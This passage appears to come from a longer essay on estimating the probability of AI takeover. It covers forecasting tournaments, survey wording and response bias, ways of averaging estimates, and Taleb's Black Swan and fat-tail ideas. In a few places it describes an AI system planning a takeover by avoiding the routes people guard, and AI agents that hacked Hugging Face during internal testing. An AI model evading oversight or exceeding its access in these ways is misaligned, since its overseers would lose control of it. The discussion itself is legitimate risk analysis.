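Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement. As of 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit to other failed negotiations, or to countries pulling out of treaties. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether developers can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main points in dispute. Freitas Groff's estimates partly support them, since his figure for the chance of extinction varied more than a hundredfold depending on how he combined his comparisons.

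A forecaster could also derive a probability from a theory, as researchers can for asteroids. They have records of thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as size rises, and they can extend that pattern to impacts larger than anyone has seen. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has anything comparable for AI. Carlsmith multiplies probabilities for six premises, but each of those probabilities is a judgement and not derived from a theory.

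Forecasters who can't explain a number may still ask to be trusted on their track record. In geopolitics this is reasonable, because scoring rules can show who does well over many questions. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score on the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score can identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and the penalty there is tiny. With a floor of ε, the number of questions needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a floor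 of 1 percent, that is on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Gross exaggeration would show up with even fewer. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events should expect at least one to happen, since the chance of none is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. People who exaggerate small risks can therefore be caught in principle. It is harder to find several hundred rare events that resemble an AI takeover closely enough for skill at forecasting them to carry over, which is the reference class problem again.

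### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to guess at it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this point in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says that hearings and workshops on AI policy already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without anyone saying how large. Published probabilities may be wrong, but they let people see where they disagree. AI Impacts similarly describes policy decisions as bets on guesses about the future, and prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unspoken guess of whoever has to decide.

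Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the probability of a loss that a government values at $1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if that probability is above 0.2 percent, because half of 0.2 percent of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A government that turns it down because the probability is unknown is acting as if the probability were below 0.2 percent.

This is a good reply, but it supports less precision than it may seem to. The government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2 percent. The disagreement doesn't matter much if nearly every estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, but the numbers can't settle the question if the threshold lies in the middle of the estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of superforecasters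 gave 1 percent or less. A threshold of 3 percent would divide the experts in half.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the danger. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies suited to a range of risks should also work when the risk is high. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That may be a sound principle for a democracy, but it only determines who loses out when nobody knows the answer, and is not evidence that the risk is low.

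### What the wording does

The median answer to AI Impacts' question ranged from 5 to 10 percent, depending on the version asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger difference when it tested two answer formats on members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. The median respondent who was asked for a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5 percent. Other respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

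The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from each. People may associate percentages with elections and odds with lotteries, or they may have picked a number near the ones they had been shown. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two effects by giving some people percentages with very unlikely examples and others odds with everyday ones.

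An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament itself, because experts had mostly formed opinions beforehand and superforecasters are used to thinking about probability. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than a millionfold one would still be enormous. Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

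AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5 percent when they mean something tiny. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1. Many others gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't. These are decent arguments against a simple slip in converting a belief into a percentage. They are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no particular probability in mind until they filled in the form, in which case the form may have strongly influenced their answers.

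Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the questions themselves. AI Impacts invited him to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

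His complaint applies to the question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, which is conditional on such machines existing. Someone who answers 5 percent, but thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the machines will exist, puts the overall chance of extremely bad effects from such machines at 2.5 percent. But the question about extinction or disempowerment covers "future AI advances" without any assumption about how far they will go, and its median answer was also 5 percent.

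Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey's question about extinction doesn't specify how it would happen or what the AI could do. Leaving out the mechanism does make the answers harder to interpret, but specifying one would limit them to that scenario. Dietterich's broader criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and they don't have to defend their numbers in the survey.

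### Who answers

About 85 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would be too high. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. If only a third of everyone invited held that view, worried researchers would have had to respond at twice the rate of the others (22.5 percent against 11.25 percent) to produce this result. If only a tenth held it, the rates would have had to be 75 percent and about 8 percent.

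A twofold difference is quite possible in an ordinary opinion survey, but AI Impacts tried to prevent one. It paid respondents, sent reminders, and described the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15 percent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before reaching that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few people can have quit partway through because they objected to the questions.

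Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken a fifteen-minute survey out of concern about extinction, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for the headline figure. Some groups that responded less often, such as researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia, even gave higher estimates.

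This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it also makes the 5 percent weaker as expert opinion. Some of these respondents couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable, and values them mainly because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Other critics worry that the survey misses people who weren't invited or were too busy to respond. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects the survey attracts more junior people, and notes that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI and ethics.

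Selection may be a bigger problem in the forecasting tournament, which demanded months of work. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51 percent compared with 19 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can use a high P(doom) to signal membership in AI safety circles, and that with so little evidence available, forecasts mostly reflect people's prior beliefs. That would help explain why months of discussion changed so few minds, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

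### A vote share mistaken for a probability

Even a careful survey team can misreport what its respondents said. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel. According to the original summary, the average expert put the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23 percent and the chance of slow progress at 28 percent. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and write prize-worthy novels.

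The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. Treating their answers as the probability of each scenario is like confusing a candidate's expected share of the vote with the chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure the candidate will win.

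Suppose one expert is certain that 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario and the rest will choose something slower. That expert would answer 23 while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Another expert might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. If she reported the average, she would also answer 23. Their answers would be identical even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

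Readers pointed out the error, and the institute changed its report to describe the figures as predictions about the panel. The correction also affects estimates of catastrophe, because combining the panel's later medians for rapid and slow progress requires a probability for each scenario. The 23 percent is a prediction about the panel, so it can't be used as one of those probabilities.

### How the forecasters have done so far

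By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
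| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple prediction that nothing would change, or the one that current trends would continue.

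Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, someone who understands why disasters are rare and someone who always predicts that nothing will happen have similarly good records until a disaster happens, so a good record is weak evidence of understanding.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero, so neither the worried forecasters nor the calm ones can claim the better record in the tournament. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for judging takeover, since 38 questions over about two years are a small test and the longer-run questions haven't been resolved. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), where they describe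 existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies", meaning that people wait decades to learn whether they were right and have few good substitutes to check in the meantime.

The errors about AI progress are more informative than the overall scores, but they bear on only part of the argument. A different group of superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that AI systems of the kind Carlsmith fears would be feasible by 2070. Raising this to 100 percent, with their other answers unchanged, would only increase their overall estimate from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. Their estimate was low mostly because they expected people to contain the damage, which mathematics benchmarks don't measure. Faster progress might still make containment harder by leaving less time for it. So the errors should be much more worrying to someone whose estimate is low because they expect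 slow progress than to someone whose estimate is low because they trust society to respond.

### One set of answers, several averages

Suppose five people put the chance of takeover at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is about 13. A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

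(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036, which is a probability of about 3.5 percent.

So the same opinions can yield a headline of 3.5, 5 or 13 percent. The three methods also respond differently to extreme answers.

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13% | 3.5% |
| 50% becomes 95% | 5% | 22% | 6% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 13% | 0.9% |
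| 0.1% becomes exactly zero | 5% | 13% | 0% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and hardly changes whether the lowest is one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean is sensitive to both extremes, and a single zero makes it zero regardless of the other answers. This is a problem here because seven people in the tournament gave zero for extinction from AI.

The best method depends on why the five disagree. If exactly one of them has the right model of the world, and each is equally likely to be the one, the probability of takeover is the mean of their estimates. If each has noticed different evidence and nobody has seen all of it, the case for combining odds is stronger. The median is a reasonable choice if you suspect that the extreme answers are careless.

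The same choice arises when one person is unsure of the risk. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 10 percent should bet as if it were about 5 percent, because a takeover would happen about that often across many such cases. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. A low middle value can fairly describe the most likely worlds but still understate the probability a person should act on.

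Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because some people had guessed too high and others too low. But on the AI questions, most participants were wrong in the same direction. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect individual errors about extinction to cancel out, and there is no outcome to check those forecasts against.

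### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a particular weakness, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have pointed out. Someone who calculates that a disaster has a one in a million chance has usually relied on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

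where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound and P(X|not A) is its probability if it isn't.

Suppose a sceptic's argument implies that the chance of an AI takeover this century is one in a million. She is 95 percent sure that the argument is sound, and without it she would have said 2 percent. Her overall probability should be

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percent, which is a thousand times what her argument implied. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Even to get down to two in a million, she would have to be 99.995 percent sure of her argument. A second argument would help if it were independent of the first. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing, both would fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and her total would be about one in 20,000. But two arguments that both assume slow AI progress could easily fail together.

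The correction is large only when the low estimate depends mainly on one argument. If it were large for every conceivable disaster, the reasoning would be useless, because nobody is completely certain of any argument. For example, someone might be only 95 percent sure of their favourite argument that aliens won't land on Earth next year, but that doesn't give a landing a 0.1 percent chance. If that argument failed, there would still be plenty of other reasons to think a landing extremely unlikely, so P(X|not A) is tiny and the total stays tiny.

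Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong hardly changes moderate estimates, but it lowers very high ones. Suppose someone's argument implies a 5 percent risk of takeover. If they are 95 percent sure of the argument and would estimate 10 percent without it, their overall estimate should be 5.25 percent. If the argument instead implies a 95 percent risk, and they are 80 percent sure of it and would estimate 5 percent without it, their overall estimate should be 77 percent.

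To estimate the chance of an AI takeover, people therefore have to decide what probability they would give if their main argument failed. A worried person might fall back on the surveys and say 5 or 10 percent. A sceptic might say that machines have never taken power from people and that most predictions of doom have been false, so the fallback should be very low too. No formula can show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the 5 percent chance of error in the example is another guess.

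Some guesses are still much harder to defend than others. If Thorstad's old figure of one in five million had rested on a single argument, and his estimate without it would have been 2 percent, then the argument could have had at most a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Few arguments about the future of a new technology are that reliable, so he would have done better to dispute the 2 percent.

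## What a Black Swan is, and whether an AI takeover would be one

A very low estimate of a risk may rest on a good argument, or it may only mean that the danger is unlike anything the person has seen. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about uncertainty, made the second possibility famous. Europeans believed that all swans were white, because every swan they knew of was white, until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Australia around 1697. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, uses the bird's name, with capital letters, for an event that meets three conditions:

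1. It lies outside normal expectations, because past experience gives no convincing reason to think it possible.
2. Its impact is extreme.
3. Once it has happened, people find explanations that make it look predictable.

A Black Swan can be good or bad. Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet and the stock market's recovery after the crash of 1987. In a footnote to the second edition's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he adds that the absence of a highly expected event is also a Black Swan. So for someone nearly certain that superhuman AI will kill everyone, it would be a Black Swan if people built it and thrived.

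### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb explains the first condition with a story about a turkey, adapted from one the philosopher Bertrand Russell told about a chicken. A farmer feeds the turkey daily for 1,000 days, and each meal makes it more confident that people are kind to turkeys. The butcher then kills it just before Thanksgiving.

Suppose the turkey used Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for learning from experience. After n days without an exception, the rule gives a 1 / (n + 2) chance of an exception the next day. The turkey would estimate its chance of being killed the next day at about 8 percent after ten days and 0.1 percent after 1,000. Its estimate would be lowest on the night before the slaughter, even though it had calculated correctly. The butcher, who knew the date, would have put the chance that night at nearly 100 percent.

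The same event can therefore be a Black Swan for one observer but not for another. According to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. Taleb thinks the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for everyone.

A columnist in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* reasons somewhat like the turkey. The columnist had lived through warnings about nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate change without humanity being wiped out, and so was sceptical of the new warnings about AI, but is becoming less so. A run of false alarms is a fair reason to trust alarms less. However, only survivors can look back on such a record, so it would look the same whether the dangers were small or humanity was lucky.

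The turkey story doesn't show that AI is dangerous, either. Someone who has crossed a bridge safely 1,000 times and expects to do so again tomorrow is usually right. That expectation has better support than the turkey's because engineers know why the bridge stays up, while the turkey didn't know why the farmer was feeding it.

### Stories, games and exposure

Taleb argues that the narrative fallacy helps hide Black Swans from people. This is the habit of joining facts into a story with clear causes, which makes the past look more predictable than it was and can also distort forecasts. A scenario in which an AI system copies itself, bribes a laboratory worker and releases a virus may sound more convincing than "an AI system somehow gains control", even though it can't be more probable, because the vague version includes it. Detail can also make reassuring stories too convincing, such as one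 in which a small accident frightens governments into passing the right law.

The ludic fallacy, from the Latin word for game, is treating uncertainty in real life like uncertainty in a casino, where the rules and the odds are known. Taleb's book describes a casino that made this mistake itself. It controlled its gambling risks well but lost a fortune when a tiger mauled its star performer. Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, that he had made a similar objection to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on decisions, because people in experiments know the odds and the payoffs, which people in the real world don't know very well.

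Someone who gives takeover a 10 percent chance is in that position. That is a reason not to treat the 10 percent like a casino's odds, though it isn't a reason to give up on having a credence.

Taleb advises worrying less about forecasting the event and more about how much damage it could do. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, he imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors by 10 September 2001. The doors would have prevented the next day's attacks even if nobody had predicted them. But the legislator would have got no credit, since the public would have seen only the cost.

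With AI, people could reduce their exposure by limiting what a system can access and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. These measures would help against many kinds of failure, including some nobody has thought of, and people could adopt them without deciding whether the chance of a takeover is 1 percent or 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work across a range of risks for much the same reason.

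The advice is incomplete, though, because people can only reduce exposures they know about, and a protection can create a new exposure. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after 2001. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

### Grey swans, gray rhinos, dragon kings and Knight's uncertainty

A grey swan is an event that people know could happen but assume is unlikely. Someone who gives AI takeover a 2 percent chance and carries on as before is treating it as a grey swan. The writer Michele Wucker uses "gray rhino" for a danger that people neglect even though it is probable and obvious. Takeover looks more like a gray rhino to Christiano, who calls the risk within three years high and thinks companies are moving too fast.

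The physicist Didier Sornette uses "dragon king" for an extreme event that has a different origin from the smaller events around it. Paris, for example, is much larger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities, because it has been the centre of the state for centuries. Sornette thinks many crises are dragon kings, with causes such as feedback loops and tipping points, and that people who monitor those causes can sometimes predict one. If an AI takeover followed from an intelligence explosion, it might be a dragon king. We could then learn little about its probability from small AI accidents, but measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems could give some warning.

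The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knight's uncertainty is a state of knowledge, not a type of event, so a person can be uncertain in this sense about something they already consider possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of extinction from AI is close to this. They know about the danger, so it wouldn't be unforeseen, but they think nobody has grounds for estimating its probability.

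### Four past events

Taleb counts the First World War as a Black Swan, but whether it was one depends on which event you mean. European armies had detailed plans for a large war, and writers had been predicting one for years. Investors seem to have been less prepared, since government bond prices barely moved until late July 1914. A European war was probably a grey swan for most informed people, while four years of slaughter and the fall of four empires came much closer to a Black Swan. In Walker's interview, Taleb similarly objects to asking whether there will be a war, yes or no, because a war could kill two people or 600,000. "A disaster caused by AI" covers a similarly wide range of outcomes. Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect one that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, so a disaster of that size would hardly be a Black Swan for them.

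The attacks of 11 September show that an event can be familiar from fiction and still come as a shock. In Tom Clancy's 1994 novel *Debt of Honor*, a pilot crashes an airliner into the US Capitol. Millions of people had read about something similar, but airlines and air defences weren't prepared for such an attack.

The internet is harder to classify. Its designers set out to connect computers, so the network itself can't have surprised them much, but few people foresaw how it would affect shops, newspapers and politics. It also spread over decades, so a Black Swan can arrive slowly. If companies and governments handed functions to AI one at a time, the overall result might still be a shock even if each step was expected.

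Taleb said COVID-19 wasn't a Black Swan, though many people called it one. He told Walker that he had written about pandemics in *The Black Swan* and had worried about Ebola years before COVID-19. In January 2020 he and Yaneer Bar-Yam wrote a memo urging early action, and it reached a friend of theirs in the White House.

It is not obvious that Taleb can flatly deny that COVID-19 was a Black Swan. If what counts as a Black Swan depends on the observer, then COVID-19 was one for anyone who had never thought about pandemics. His denial makes more sense if the test is what people could have learned from the past. There had been many pandemics, so anyone who looked would have found convincing reasons to expect another.

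### The three conditions applied to takeover

Whether takeover meets the first condition depends on which of these two readings you use. If the condition is about what people expect, takeover fails it for anyone who follows the debate. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. By 2016, when Idle Words' talk *Superintelligence* mocked the whole idea, the computer that takes over the world was a science-fiction cliché. People now argue about the probability. In Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim puts the chance of extinction from AI at "not zero" and says anything more precise would be a guess, while Hinton's figure is 10 to 20 percent within three decades.

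The answer is less clear on the second reading, which is about what the past shows. Pandemics had happened before 2020, but no AI system has taken control of a society. The evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with other species and the much smaller incidents of 2026. Worried people and sceptics disagree about whether this evidence points "convincingly" to the possibility of takeover. On this reading, takeover is closer to a Black Swan than COVID-19 was, despite the published numbers.

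The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks those numbers contain little information about the world. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects the superforecasters' low figures are closer to the truth. If she is right that we are clueless, publishing probabilities hasn't made takeover much more foreseeable. But it has made people aware of the possibility, and those who have discussed it for years couldn't honestly say that a takeover came as a complete surprise.

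People's behaviour doesn't settle whether they really expect a takeover. An Irish Times columnist asks why anyone should save for a pension if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will soon be dead. That chance makes a pension worth roughly 10 percent less, so saving may still make sense for someone who believes it.

| Observer | View beforehand | Would takeover be a Black Swan for them? |
|---|---|---|
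| Researcher who gives takeover a 10 percent chance | Serious possibility | No |
| Engineer who is sure that AI is only a tool | Fantasy | Yes |
| Person who has seen the films but never taken the idea seriously | Fiction | Probably |
| Researcher who expects a cyberattack when the takeover happens through ordinary business contracts | Serious possibility, wrong route | The takeover, no; the route, yes |
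| AI system that plans the takeover | Its own plan | No |

If an AI takeover happened, it seems quite likely that the route would be a surprise. Taleb points out that knowing your weak spots may not help if your enemy knows that you know them. An AI system planning a takeover would have a reason to avoid every route people were guarding, and if it were much more capable than people, it might find one that nobody had described.

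Taleb's book also explains why forecasters would struggle to describe such a route. A Stone Age thinker who wants to predict the future must predict the wheel or miss most of what matters, but anyone who can describe a wheel well enough to predict it already knows how to build one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, compares this with an argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She considers it baseless to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030, partly because nobody can specify what machines would have to do to build machines smarter than us. Häggström replies that if we could expect only those inventions that we can already specify, we could never expect any invention before somebody made it. Hattiangadi still has a point about dates, since being unable to describe an invention is no reason to expect it within four years.

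An AI takeover meets the second condition almost by definition. Even if people went on living comfortably, their permanent loss of control over the future would be one of the largest events in history.

Nobody can check the third condition before a takeover, or after one that kills everyone. Perhaps it is enough that people would explain the event if they could. Survivors could point to the Hugging Face attack, the resignations and the warnings of September 2026, and wonder how anyone had missed the signs. They might forget how many intelligent people saw the same signs and expected things to turn out fine. If no takeover happens, people will be just as tempted to say that the fears were obviously silly. Surveys and dated forecasts offer some protection against hindsight in both cases, because they record what people thought before they knew the outcome.

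### A Black Swan with a 5 percent probability

Someone who calls an AI takeover a Black Swan and also gives it a 5 percent chance seems to contradict themselves. An event with a 5 percent chance is about as surprising as four heads in a row when you toss a coin, which is unusual but wouldn't make anyone rethink their view of the world. For someone who put the chance at one in five million, as Thorstad once did for existential catastrophe, the event would be about as surprising as 22 heads in a row, and they would start to doubt the assumptions behind their estimate.

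An event can be a Black Swan even if someone has assigned it a probability. The turkey's estimate was 0.1 percent, about the chance of ten heads in a row. Taleb gives no cut-off, but 5 percent is high enough that anyone who gives that estimate has already found some reason to take the event seriously, which is hard to reconcile with Taleb's first condition.

Someone can sensibly hold both views in two ways. They can mean that takeover would be a Black Swan for other people, such as politicians who have never considered it, or they can apply the label only to the route by which takeover happens. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of takeover at 3 percent through all the routes she can describe and 2 percent through routes she hasn't thought of. Her total is 5 percent, so by her estimates, if a takeover happens, there is a 40 percent chance that she won't have imagined how. Builders do something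 similar when they add 10 percent to a budget for problems they can't name, but they can check how far earlier projects went over budget. The researcher's 2 percent is a guess because she has no earlier takeovers to look at.

Calling an event a Black Swan can also be an excuse. A bank that uses the term for a crash is suggesting that nobody could have prepared for it. AI companies would struggle to use this excuse after a takeover, because their staff have publicly put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more.

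### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb has said little about AI takeover, and most of it is sceptical. His fullest remarks are in the interview with Walker, which probably dates from 2024. Asked whether his version of the precautionary principle might one day apply to AI, he answered, "I don't immediately see anything about AI, why we should stop AI". He said that a robot could not climb stairs, and called a robot colony that takes over the world "a stretch of the imagination". He also said that people can shut down a computer, and then it no longer affects their lives. He found it strange that people who hadn't understood the threat from genetically modified organisms were now obsessed with AI.

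Walker objected that robots weren't the main concern, because AI might first automate AI research and improve itself, which would make problems such as robotics much easier to solve. Taleb replied, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." When Walker asked what should happen if it could, he said, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints." He opposed restricting research in advance, and later added, "Once AI starts multiplying, let me know."

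So he doesn't rule out constraints, but he wants to see evidence first, and some has since appeared. By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research, but people still set the direction, so the condition Walker described is at most partly met.

Taleb's position on AI is less cautious than his position on COVID-19, when he wanted governments to act while the number of cases was still small. He could fairly reply that the virus was already multiplying and AI was not. He also distinguishes research from release. For example, he objects to planting genetically modified crops in nature but not to studying them. This distinction works less well for AI, because an AI system can reach the outside world before it is released. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them internally.

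Taleb's more recent comments are about money. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that someone would make a lot of money from AI, but not necessarily today's leaders, and that investors always need protection against large falls (Kniazhevich, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports an October 2026 interview in which he warned about technology becoming a danger to its creators. His examples were computer pioneers whose businesses got into trouble, so the warning seems to be about business failure rather than AI takeover.

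Taleb doesn't call an AI takeover a Black Swan in any of these remarks, or give a probability for one. Other people have applied his ideas to it. A journalist writing in Grist about Taleb's case against genetically modified crops suggested that an AI that replicates itself and takes over the world would be a catastrophe worth taking precautions against, even if it seems very unlikely.

AI researchers also use the term, usually for something broader than takeover. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, argues that black swan events are inevitable in complex AI systems. It defines one as a large gap between how well a plan works in the system's model of the world and how well it works in reality. A delivery robot that treats a frozen lake as a road would be an example. Even if some such failures are inevitable, it doesn't follow that a takeover is. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and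 colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can occur even when the world stays the same, because people misjudge how likely or how bad something is. This is closer to Taleb's example of the turkey, which misjudged its risk even though the farmer's plans never changed.

### Beneficial Black Swans

Taleb thinks almost no important discovery or technology came from planning. In his view, people tinkered and occasionally noticed something valuable. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928 because mould had contaminated one of his dishes. *On the Plumage of Birds* therefore advises people to seek out surprises in fields such as science, where they usually have little to lose and a lot to gain from an experiment.

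The possibility of unforeseen benefits is a serious argument against broad restrictions on AI. If AI systems can find cures or materials that nobody would have thought to look for, a list of the benefits we can foresee will leave out some of the largest. If a restriction prevented such a discovery, nobody would know what had been lost, just as nobody thanks the legislator who prevents an attack.

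But the case for tinkering depends on failures doing little harm. Fleming's worst likely outcome was a ruined dish. If takeover is a real possibility, the developers of the most capable systems can't assume their worst outcome is that small, and a later success couldn't make up for a takeover.

Investors who follow Taleb deal with this by separating the two kinds of exposure. In Walker's example of the "barbell" strategy, someone puts 90 percent of their money into very safe assets and spreads the other 10 percent over many speculative bets, so they can't lose more than a tenth of it on the bets. The equivalent for AI might be to encourage thousands of projects whose failures stay local, such as models that suggest molecules for a laboratory to test, and to be much stricter with general systems that can act on their own across the internet. How well this would work depends on which systems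 produce the good surprises. If narrow models can produce most of them, people would lose few of them by being cautious about general systems. But if the best discoveries require the same general systems that could take control, people can't pursue those discoveries without also risking a takeover.

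## Fat tails: when rare extremes decide the average

A distribution has a fat tail when rare extreme values account for much of its total or average. Everyone knows that pandemics happen, for example, but a handful of them caused most of the pandemic deaths in history, which makes the average death toll very hard to estimate. Unlike a Black Swan, which depends on what the observer expected, a fat tail is a property of the distribution, and people can know about it in advance.

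### Height, wealth and the Pareto distribution

Human height has thin tails. If the tallest man on record, at 272 centimetres, joins 1,000 adults with an average height of 170 centimetres, the average rises by a tenth of a centimetre. Wealth, by contrast, has fat tails. If the same 1,000 people own $100,000 each on average and someone with $100 billion joins them, the average rises to about $100 million, and the newcomer owns 99.9 percent of the total.

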